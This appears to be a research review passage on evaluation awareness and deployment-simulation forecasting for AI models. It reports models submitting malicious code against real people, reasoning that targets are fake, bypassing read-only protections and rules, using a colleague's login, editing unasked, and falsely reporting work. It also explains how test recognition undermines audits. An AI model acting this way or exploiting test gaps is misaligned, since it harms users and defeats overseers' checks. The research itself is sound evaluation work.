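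Ahlqvist and colleagues argue that the changes in concerning behaviour indicate that evaluation awareness affects audits, and that ordinary audits may underestimate misbehaviour in some Claude models. They may be right, but their own analysis supports a simpler explanation for much of the change, which is that the models faced different temptations. They also cite Gram, an auditing framework for Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage almost to zero. Because the two changes were made together, the effect of realism alone is again unclear.

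### Changing only what the model believes

To find out whether recognising a test causes a model to behave differently, researchers need to keep the task the same and change only what the model believes about it. One approach is to delete or insert remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning, then let it continue from there. Because the scenario is the same, any difference in behaviour must come from the edit. In experiments that Hobbhahn describes, models showed more covert harmful behaviour when these remarks were deleted and less when they were inserted, as expected if recognising a test makes a model more careful.

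Experiments that delete the sentence where a model says it is being tested may underestimate the effect of recognising a test, because the model can still recognise it without that sentence. Inserting a sentence such as "this could be a safety test" may overestimate the effect, because it also reminds the model that safety matters. Researchers could control for this by inserting a safety reminder that doesn't mention testing. The model might also notice that somebody else wrote part of its reasoning.

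Adding information to the prompt avoids that last problem but still gives mixed results. The single line that sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 hardly affected Fable 5.1, and the agents in OpenAI's study responded to the stated purpose of an evaluation rather than to being in one. "Evaluation awareness" seems to cover at least two beliefs that can have opposite effects: that somebody is checking the model's conduct, which gives it a reason to be careful, and that nobody real could get hurt, which gives it less reason to be.

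### Rewriting prompts to look like real use

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to change the appearance of a test without changing its content. They started with 371 role-playing prompts that cast a model as someone with a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each prompt in a more conversational style. The researchers then kept the version that scored as most like deployment on a linear probe that Nguyen and colleagues had built from yes-or-no answers about being in an evaluation.

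The probe's average score rose by 30%, and the share of prompts it classified as deployment rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Randomly altered prompts scored about the same as the originals. Six models answered both sets, and three other models labelled each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

| Model | Honest, before → after | Deceptive, before → after | Refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
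| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 → 83 | 350 → 204 | 0 → 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 → 72 | 336 → 204 | 12 → 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24 → 141 | 205 → 97 | 142 → 133 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 → 73 | 234 → 147 | 82 → 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21 → 50 | 342 → 258 | 7 → 62 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49 → 54 | 291 → 281 | 31 → 36 |

When the prompts looked more like real use, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as a response to evaluation cues. They write that benchmarks overestimate how trustworthy models are, but also that benchmarks can make models look artificially untrustworthy. The drop in deception supports only the second claim.

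The rewriting also changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and a manager asks what happened. The model invents a technical problem, as the character would. In the rewritten version, a user who has missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and the model advises the user to be honest. A model could easily write lines for a lying character but refuse to advise a real person to lie, without considering whether it was in a test.

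Other details support the same conclusion. The probe still classified nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts as tests, yet Llama's rate of deceptive answers fell by 39 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues also found that prompts with larger increases in probe score were more likely to switch the model away from deception. But a more complete change from role-play to a request for advice could have caused both the larger increases and the switches. Devbunova later found that similar probes are sensitive to format, which is another reason for caution.

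The study also has the problem of optimising against a judge, because it selected rewrites with a probe of Llama's activations. Llama then showed the largest fall in deception, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that using its probe may have given it a "home field advantage". A cleaner experiment would include a third set of prompts that ask for advice but keep the stiff format of a benchmark. If deception fell just as much on those, the change of task would be the cause.

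### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person

AISI's October 2026 replay tested the belief that nobody real is involved. Järviniemi and colleagues started it at the point in the July incident where Claude Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code. They edited the summary that an agent's software substitutes for the earlier conversation during a long task, then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator provided the results of its commands.

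Adding evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person changed what Mythos 5 said when asked, but it did not lower the attack rate, even with all sixteen edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, 95% interval roughly 4% to 30%).

This last result is alarming, but it also makes the earlier one easier to interpret. A direct instruction in the summary stopped most of the attacks, so Mythos 5 was using the summary. Information that the target was a real person was not enough to stop the model from attacking.

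Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, there was clear evidence of a gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The models' reasoning suggests that their belief that the maintainer is simulated sometimes follows from their plan. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and none for the opposite conclusion. They call this motivated reasoning.

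If they are right, a correlation between stated awareness and misbehaviour could be misleading. A model might attack because it thinks the target is fake, or it might say the target is fake because it is already going to attack. Making the scenario more realistic would prevent attacks only in the first case. In many of the attacks, the models did not discuss harm at all, and explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of runs with an attack, depending on the model.

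The replay has limits too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original runs. The replay began from the most severe of these, just before the malicious submission, so it measures whether the model would abandon an attack rather than how often it would start one. Mythos 5 saw simulated command results only when it continued the task, not when it answered questions, and flaws in those results might have convinced it that the situation was fake.

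### What an unchanged result can show

In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, making audits more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked its tests. Misbehaviour also stayed roughly the same in Anthropic's revision of Petri. One explanation is that these models behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. That would be good news for evaluators, but an unchanged rate is weak evidence for this explanation.

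The models may still have recognised that the more realistic version was a test, as Opus 4.8 usually could with refined audits. A model might also misbehave more because it no longer suspects a test, but less because the opportunity is harder to notice, and these two effects could cancel out.

Studies with small samples can also miss large effects. With 50 independent audits of each kind and a misbehaviour rate near 50%, the rate would have to change by about 28 percentage points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With a rate near 10%, it would have to change by about 17 points.

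The AISI replay gives a more informative null result than the comparisons between audits, because the researchers checked that their edits changed the model's answers and that another edit could change its actions. But it tested only one belief in one situation, so it doesn't show that suspecting an alignment test has no effect. The same investigation found that models generally held back when they suspected one.

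Researchers could make future null results more informative by including a model known to behave differently when it recognises a test. One candidate is Donnelly and colleagues' model, which marks its answers with a section sign when it believes it is being evaluated. If a more realistic audit doesn't reduce the number of section signs, it probably hasn't changed that model's belief, and an unchanged rate of misbehaviour in other models would be weak evidence about whether awareness matters. If the signs disappear but another model misbehaves as often as before, the null result is more convincing, although the second model might still recognise tests that the first one misses.

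## Replaying real conversations and checking the forecasts

An evaluator can start from a real conversation instead of inventing a realistic scenario. In deployment simulation, a developer takes conversations between users and its current model, deletes the last answer in each, and has an unreleased model write a new one. The developer uses the share of new answers that contain misbehavior to forecast how often the model will misbehave once people are using it. After release, the developer can check whether the forecast was right.

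### How a replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model answer each message.
3. Have an automated auditor search the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
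4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, stop changing it, and count how often the grader flags an answer. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 new answers for harassment, the forecast is that it will also flag 20 of every 100,000 answers after release.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on four ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. The forecasts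 therefore apply best to ordinary chats.

A replay covers only one answer, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Can the model tell a replay from real use?

Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations with replays of those conversations and with traditional evaluations, including scheming tests, impossible coding tasks and competition mathematics. They showed each transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether the transcript came from real use or an evaluation.

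This detector classified 98.9–100% of transcripts in every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The gap implies a total variation distance of at least 0.93. The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms were largely conversations in which users were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

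According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the model flagged 5.1% of the replays, so its answers barely distinguished replays from real use.

Williams and colleagues also scanned the models' reasoning. GPT-5.2 stated that somebody was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of transcripts from the two groups of alignment evaluations. It reasoned about how somebody would grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming, in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of those transcripts. For all three measures, the rate in replays was within 2.6 times the rate in real use.

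These results are less surprising than they look, because a replay and a real conversation differ only in the last answer. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue conversations its predecessor wrote and might detect that the earlier answers don't sound like its own.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues made 60 forecasts, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting either 15 or about 7 cases per 100,000 when the true number is 10.

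The correlation between forecast and outcome is a weak test of the forecasts, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model. Even a forecast of no change gets most of the ranking right. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88, and reusing GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 answers.

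| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Falsely reporting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
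| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three rows are successes because the rates changed a lot and the replay predicted the direction and rough size of the change. The worst failure is the last row, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

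Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had committed to a way of scoring the forecasts. If the grader flags K of N real answers and the forecast rate was p, the loss is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower loss is better. The formula heavily penalises a forecast close to zero for something that turns out to happen. Common kinds of misbehaviour also affect the average much more than rare ones.

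By this score, the replay was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). The replay had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher because of one category, fabricated facts. Without that category, the replay's average loss would have been lower, though not significantly.

Williams and colleagues also compared the replay with Challenging Prompts, an evaluation OpenAI already used. It consists of real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave, and it covers nine kinds of harmful content. To turn its scores into rates, they fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. The replay did better in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047).

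That p-value should be read with some caution. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and the difference from Challenging Prompts was not significant in those forecasts (p = 0.13). It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected a coding error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse. Williams and colleagues therefore don't describe the final result as confirmatory.

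### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases that both methods covered, the replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

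Three of the six wrong forecasts from Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the evaluation predicted no change each time. Excluding extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, only which changes the replay predicts. In the published figures, the replay predicted a change that large in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. That is useful, but all 12 cases concern harmful content and come from one company's models.

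A test can contain only genuine text and still give a poor estimate of how a model will behave. Challenging Prompts are real user messages, so a model has little reason to think that somebody invented them. They still predicted less well in this comparison, probably because they are an unusual selection of what users write.

### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong for two reasons. The simulation may run the model differently from the real product, which is called environment error, or users may bring different conversations to the new model than they brought to the old one, which is called prefix error.

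Williams and colleagues separated the effect of the prefixes from that of the environment by having GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations after release. Because the prefixes came from the right model, any difference between the replayed and real rates had to come from the environment or chance. They then compared this replay with the original one, in which GPT-5.4 had continued GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays used the same model and software, so the difference between them came from the prefixes.

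Environment error caused most of the biggest mistakes, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so fixing only one might make some forecasts worse.

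This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The developer can also measure environment error before a release by having the current model replay its own conversations and comparing the result with that model's known rates.

Newer prefixes would probably help too. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. The study drew prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but Williams and colleagues now think recent weeks might have been better. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, so users may not have caused all the variation.

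### Replaying agents that use tools

A coding agent's next step depends on what its commands return. If a replayed agent opens a file, the replay has to supply the file as it was during the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems would solve this, but it could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, invent the results. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

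- the original session, so that it could repeat the real result when the new model ran the same command
- a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands that didn't need a network
- a searchable database of commands and their results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance. Each kind helped when added alone, and the benefits seemed to add up.

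Copying tool failures from the original session may also help a simulation match how suspicious models are in real use. In a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a commenter suggests that models tend to mention being tested when tools produce errors or a file changes unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulation. If so, a simulator whose tools never fail would make a model less suspicious than real use does.

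The 49.5% figure has two weaknesses. The researchers improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the simulator may have adapted to that judge. Also, GPT-5.4 wrote the real endings, while GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones. If the judge found GPT-5.5's style more convincing, that preference could have masked flaws in the invented tool results.

Later tests with a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave somewhat lower figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when Sol was also the model under test, the simulated ending won 42% of the time, so the judge was right in 58% of pairs. This is still far better than the audits in the previous sections, most of which won less than 30% of the time against real transcripts. But the judge in those studies compared unrelated transcripts, whereas here both endings follow the same real conversation.

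### Forecasts published before a release

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind when it releases a model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. It also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

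To predict these changes, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol replay the same conversations and compared the two replays. If the simulation overstates how common a type of misbehaviour is for both models, most of that error cancels out in the comparison. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

One of the forecasts for coding agents seems to have come true. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases similar in size to those predicted when it monitored its employees' use of the model. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the prediction easier.

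OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much after publishing them. To check a forecast, a developer has to keep the original grader and method running until the real results arrive, even while it is improving both.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The grader flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, a fall of 53%. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the fall is roughly 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

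Evaluation awareness is a more likely explanation. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but Astra might still have recognized tests without saying so, and that could explain it.

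OpenAI puts more weight on the win rate, which was 42.6% for Astra's simulated endings, because several other models produced the original sessions and their 0.76% may not be a useful guide to Astra's behavior. That objection is fair, but the win rate depends on the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may notice flaws that Sol misses. A better comparison would be how often Astra mentions tests in real coding work.

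### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given way, compared with 50% for guessing.

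Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but often not enough to tell whether a new model is better than the last. WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate OpenAI saw in real use, which shows that conversations more than a year older than a model can elicit a new fault in it.

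Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not significant. The effect was much larger for some categories. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a shaky answer as certain.

Researchers can use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat messages, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri audits. The WildChat results and the Petri scores ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

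The agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented, high-stakes scenarios that models often recognise as tests, while WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats. Recognising the tests may not have much affected how these models ranked. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that both scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as overconfidence and poor judgement about when to refuse. In that case, we could infer little from the agreement about how the models behave when the stakes are high. The Petri scores also date from January 2026 or earlier, before the most test-aware models appeared.

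### Continuing a real session towards a test

A random sample of conversations contains few moments in which a model could do something seriously wrong. Lim and Neo developed continuation audits, which keep the beginning of a real conversation but steer what follows. A model reads a real coding session and picks a natural place to cut it. An auditor then plays the user and invents the tool results for up to three exchanges, leading the target model into a chosen situation. Judges read the whole transcript but grade only what happens after the cut.

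Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, one for each combination of 100 public sessions, three target models and three situations. In one situation, the file that the target needs to edit is read-only. The targets got around the protection in 87–94% of cases. Because a model might assume the file was read-only by mistake, Lim and Neo repeated these audits with a project rule against editing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke this rule, but Kimi K3 broke it in 13 of 100 audits.

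In another situation, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow, and never requests a change. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 audits, about twice as often as the next-highest model. In the third situation, the target's login fails and a colleague's login is available. The targets used the colleague's login in 1–6% of audits, but that rate is probably too low because in some audits they never came across it.

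The realism check described earlier compares each audit's win rate with that of the session it continued. This matters because some sessions look much more realistic to a judge than others, and differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates. On average, an audit won 1.2 percentage points less often than its source session, with a 95% interval from 4.0 points less to 1.5 points more. This result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five points. Cutting both transcripts to the same length made almost no difference.

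However, the judge was probably not strong. It was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fast, cheap model that also served as the auditor. Audits built from scratch won 29% of the time under this judge, while ordinary Petri audits won only 2% of the time under Claude Opus 4.8, though on different transcripts. The judge also never compared an audit with its own source session. That test would have been harder for the audit to pass, because the two transcripts begin identically, which would have drawn the judge's attention to the part the auditor wrote.

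A target hinted that something might be a test in only 5 of the 900 audits, compared with 1 of the 100 original sessions. In one of the five, Kimi K3 wrote that an invented identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". Claude models had written the beginning of every session and none of the targets was a Claude model, so the targets may have detected that the earlier work wasn't theirs. Lim and Neo didn't measure whether they did.

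A continuation audit measures how often a model misbehaves once a situation has arisen, so its rates are not forecasts of how often the misbehavior will occur in real use. A model that gets around a read-only file in 87% of audit runs will do so in far fewer than 87% of coding sessions, because few sessions involve a read-only file. A developer could estimate the real frequency by counting how often the situation occurs in its logs and multiplying that rate by the audit's. For situations that are rare but still appear in the logs, this could take far fewer simulated runs than a random replay.

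### What an accurate forecast can prove

A test has predictive validity if its results predict what happens outside it. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues argue that developers should judge evaluations this way, and they call for safety evaluations to be "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

Checking a forecast has the advantage of testing all the assumptions behind it at once. A high realism win rate shows only that one judge couldn't find the differences between two sets of transcripts, not that the remaining differences are harmless or that the evaluators chose a sensible mix of tasks. If a model recognises replays and behaves better in them, its real rate of misbehaviour will be higher than the forecast, but if recognising them doesn't change its behaviour, the forecast will still be right.

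But this works only for misbehaviour that the grader can detect. The same grader produces both the forecast and the real rate, so anything it misses is missing from both. If a model deceived users without leaving any trace in its reasoning, the grader would find nothing before or after the release, and the forecast would look perfect. This danger is growing, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

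The check also comes after the release, when a failed forecast may already have harmed someone. It mainly helps with the next model, by giving evidence of how far to trust the method. Releasing a model to a small group first would reduce the harm from a mistake but would also give the developer fewer conversations to check.

A replay can forecast common faults accurately and still miss rare ones. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a disaster that occurs once in ten million. Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. In the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 answers, and they had to assume that their auditor would notice anything that appeared ten times.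 The only evidence for that assumption is that the auditor found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 when they ran it afterwards on a simulated release.

Sampling more of the dangerous-looking conversations and correcting for the imbalance would help with some rare failures, but not with uses that don't exist yet, because the prefixes come from what people did with the previous model. If the new model is good enough for companies to let it run their servers unsupervised, no old conversation will show how it behaves with that access. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do or has access to.

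As with virtual clinical trials, accuracy on one kind of question doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. OpenAI has most thoroughly checked forecasts about everyday chats with models that differ only slightly from their predecessors, where assuming no change is nearly as accurate.

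## How indistinguishable a test must be for its results to be trusted

How closely a test must match real use depends on what evaluators want to conclude from it, so no single AUC or win rate makes a test trustworthy. An estimate of how often a model makes ordinary mistakes can be reliable despite differences that would invalidate an argument that the model never deceives anyone on purpose.

### The basic bound

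If a model's behaviour depends only on what it observes, such as the system prompt, messages and tool results, then moving from evaluation to deployment can change its behaviour only by changing which combinations of observations it meets before acting and how often. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this as a limit on information: a model's actions can't reveal more about whether it is in a test than its observations do.

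The same assumption gives a limit on rates. Take a model that always does the same thing in the same situation, and collect all the situations in which it misbehaves. Its misbehaviour rate in evaluation is the probability of meeting one of these situations there, and its rate in deployment is the probability of meeting one in real use. These two probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance, δ, so

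|deployment rate − evaluation rate| ≤ δ

Most models behave partly at random, but this doesn't change the result. We can treat the random draw as part of the situation, and since it works the same way in tests and in real use, δ stays the same.

The bound is weak. If the best possible judge had an AUC of 0.62, matching the accuracy that AISI's researchers described as near chance, δ could be as high as 0.24, because the AUC must be at least 1/2 + δ/2. The two rates could then differ by as much as 24 percentage points.

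For example, if 24% of real conversations contained something that no test contains, and the two sets were otherwise the same, the AUC would be 0.62. A model that misbehaved in exactly those conversations would have a perfect test record and a misbehaviour rate of 24% in real use. The gap between the test and real-use rates could be even larger when the measured AUC is 0.62, because an actual judge's AUC gives only a lower bound on δ.

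Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and a model's observations carry only a hundredth of a bit of information about which one it is in. Its behavior can still differ between the two by about 12 percentage points. For this reason, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* doesn't treat its bound as enough to verify that a model is aligned.

The bound is least useful for rare misbehaviour, because it adds a fixed amount, δ, to the rate seen in tests. To conclude from a clean test record that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 real conversations, evaluators would need δ to be below 0.001. An AUC can guarantee this only if the best possible judge scores below 0.5005. Evaluators would need more than eight million independent pairs to show that even one particular judge is that close to chance.

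The bound also assumes that evaluators run the model exactly as it runs in the product. Williams and colleagues suspect that a software mismatch caused most of their largest forecasting errors, and more realistic conversations would not have fixed the mismatch.

### Covering deployment instead of resembling it

A more useful condition asks whether the tests include enough of what happens in deployment. It requires that, for every set of situations,

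probability in deployment ≤ k × probability in evaluation + r

Here k is how many times more common a situation can be in deployment than in the tests, and r is an allowance for the part of deployment that the tests don't cover even then. Applying the condition to the set of situations in which the model misbehaves gives

deployment rate ≤ k × evaluation rate + r

With k = 1, the smallest r that works is δ, so the basic bound is a special case. A larger k multiplies the evaluation rate, which adds little if that rate is very low. It may also allow a much smaller r.

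Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate in these tests were 0.1%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing them all, so evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. With k = 10 and r = 1%, the failure rate in deployment is then at most 10 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 2%. The table shows how this limit depends on the number of tests.

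| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the evaluation rate | Upper limit on the deployment rate, k = 10 and r = 1% | Upper limit on the deployment rate, k = 10 and r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 11% | 10.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1.01% | 0.11% |

With r at 1%, running a hundred times as many tests after the first 3,000 only cuts the limit from 2% to about 1%. At that stage it makes more sense to look for real situations the tests have left out.

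The condition is one-sided, so it doesn't matter how many tests look nothing like deployment as long as enough others resemble it. Suppose 90% of the tests are obviously artificial and the other 10% are perfect copies of real traffic. The best possible judge would have an AUC of 0.95. Even so, every real situation is at most ten times as likely in deployment as in the tests, so k is 10 and r is zero. Passing 3,000 such tests limits the failure rate in deployment to 1%. Evaluators would reach the same limit by running only the 300 realistic tests.

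As with δ, a judge can show that r is large but not that it is small. If a judge calls a share a of real transcripts "real" and a share b of evaluation transcripts "real", then r is at least a − kb. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detector called 94.6% of real conversations real, but at most 1.1% of the transcripts in any group of traditional evaluations. Even with k = 10, r for those evaluations is at least 0.84, so finding no failures in them guarantees almost nothing about ordinary chats. The same detector could hardly tell replays from real conversations, so its results give no reason to think that r is large for replays.

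*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) instead divides tasks into a fixed set of categories and compares each category's share of the two samples. Half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares is an estimate of δ at that level of detail. Evaluators could also use the shares to look for gaps in coverage. If database migrations make up 5% of real tasks but 0.5% of tests, they are ten times as common in deployment, and adding more of them to the tests would lower k.

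However, tasks in the same category can still differ. Real database migrations might involve millions of customer records while the simulated ones have twenty rows of invented names. A model could then tell every real migration from every simulated one, even if migrations made up the same share of both samples.

### When a real situation is recognisably real

The coverage condition helps explain why deployment awareness, a model's recognition that a situation is real, can matter even when it is rare. Suppose that 1% of real situations contain something that no test contains, and that the tests and real situations are otherwise identical. The best possible judge would have an AUC of 0.505, so by the usual measures these tests would be more realistic than any built so far. Yet r is 1% whatever the value of k, and the tests provide no direct evidence about what the model does in that 1% of situations.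 If people have a million conversations a day with the model, that is 10,000 conversations a day.

This gap in coverage may not matter for many kinds of misbehaviour. A model that sometimes gets dates wrong will probably do so about as often in recognisably real conversations as in others. The gap is a serious problem only for behaviour that might depend on whatever makes those conversations recognisable.

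*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a model's ability to recognise tests affects the evidence differently from its ability to recognise real use. If a model recognises 90% of tests but can't distinguish the other 10% from real use, that 10% is still informative. A clean record on 1,000 tests would then limit its rate of misbehaviour in real use to about 3%, provided that the 100 unrecognised tests cover real use in the right proportions. Test results become uninformative only if the model recognises nearly all the tests, but if it recognises even a small share of real use, the results don't show how it behaves there.

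Game theory leads to a similar conclusion. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant, releases it only if it passes all of them, and then uses it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, in which case its goal is to write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant failed 1% of the time in both tests and real use, passing all 1,000 tests would reduce the odds that it was misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

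That calculation fails if the assistant takes the tests into account and can always recognise them. A clean record is then no evidence of what it will do after release, though the tests can still show that it has at least the skills it displays. If the assistant can never tell tests from real use, the tests remain useful even if it is misaligned. In one version of the model, they catch it about 63% of the time, and an assistant that escapes detection writes insecure code in only about 10 of its 10,000 uses.

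An assistant may sometimes see proof of whether it is being tested or deployed, and otherwise see nothing informative. In some cases, if that proof is likely enough to appear in deployment, running more tests doesn't improve the chance of catching the assistant at all. Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking the numbers from such simple models literally. The version with indistinguishable tests implies that enough testing can make the possible harm as small as one likes, but this doesn't hold if evaluators can't recognise some of the harm, or if the assistant is occasionally certain that it has been deployed.

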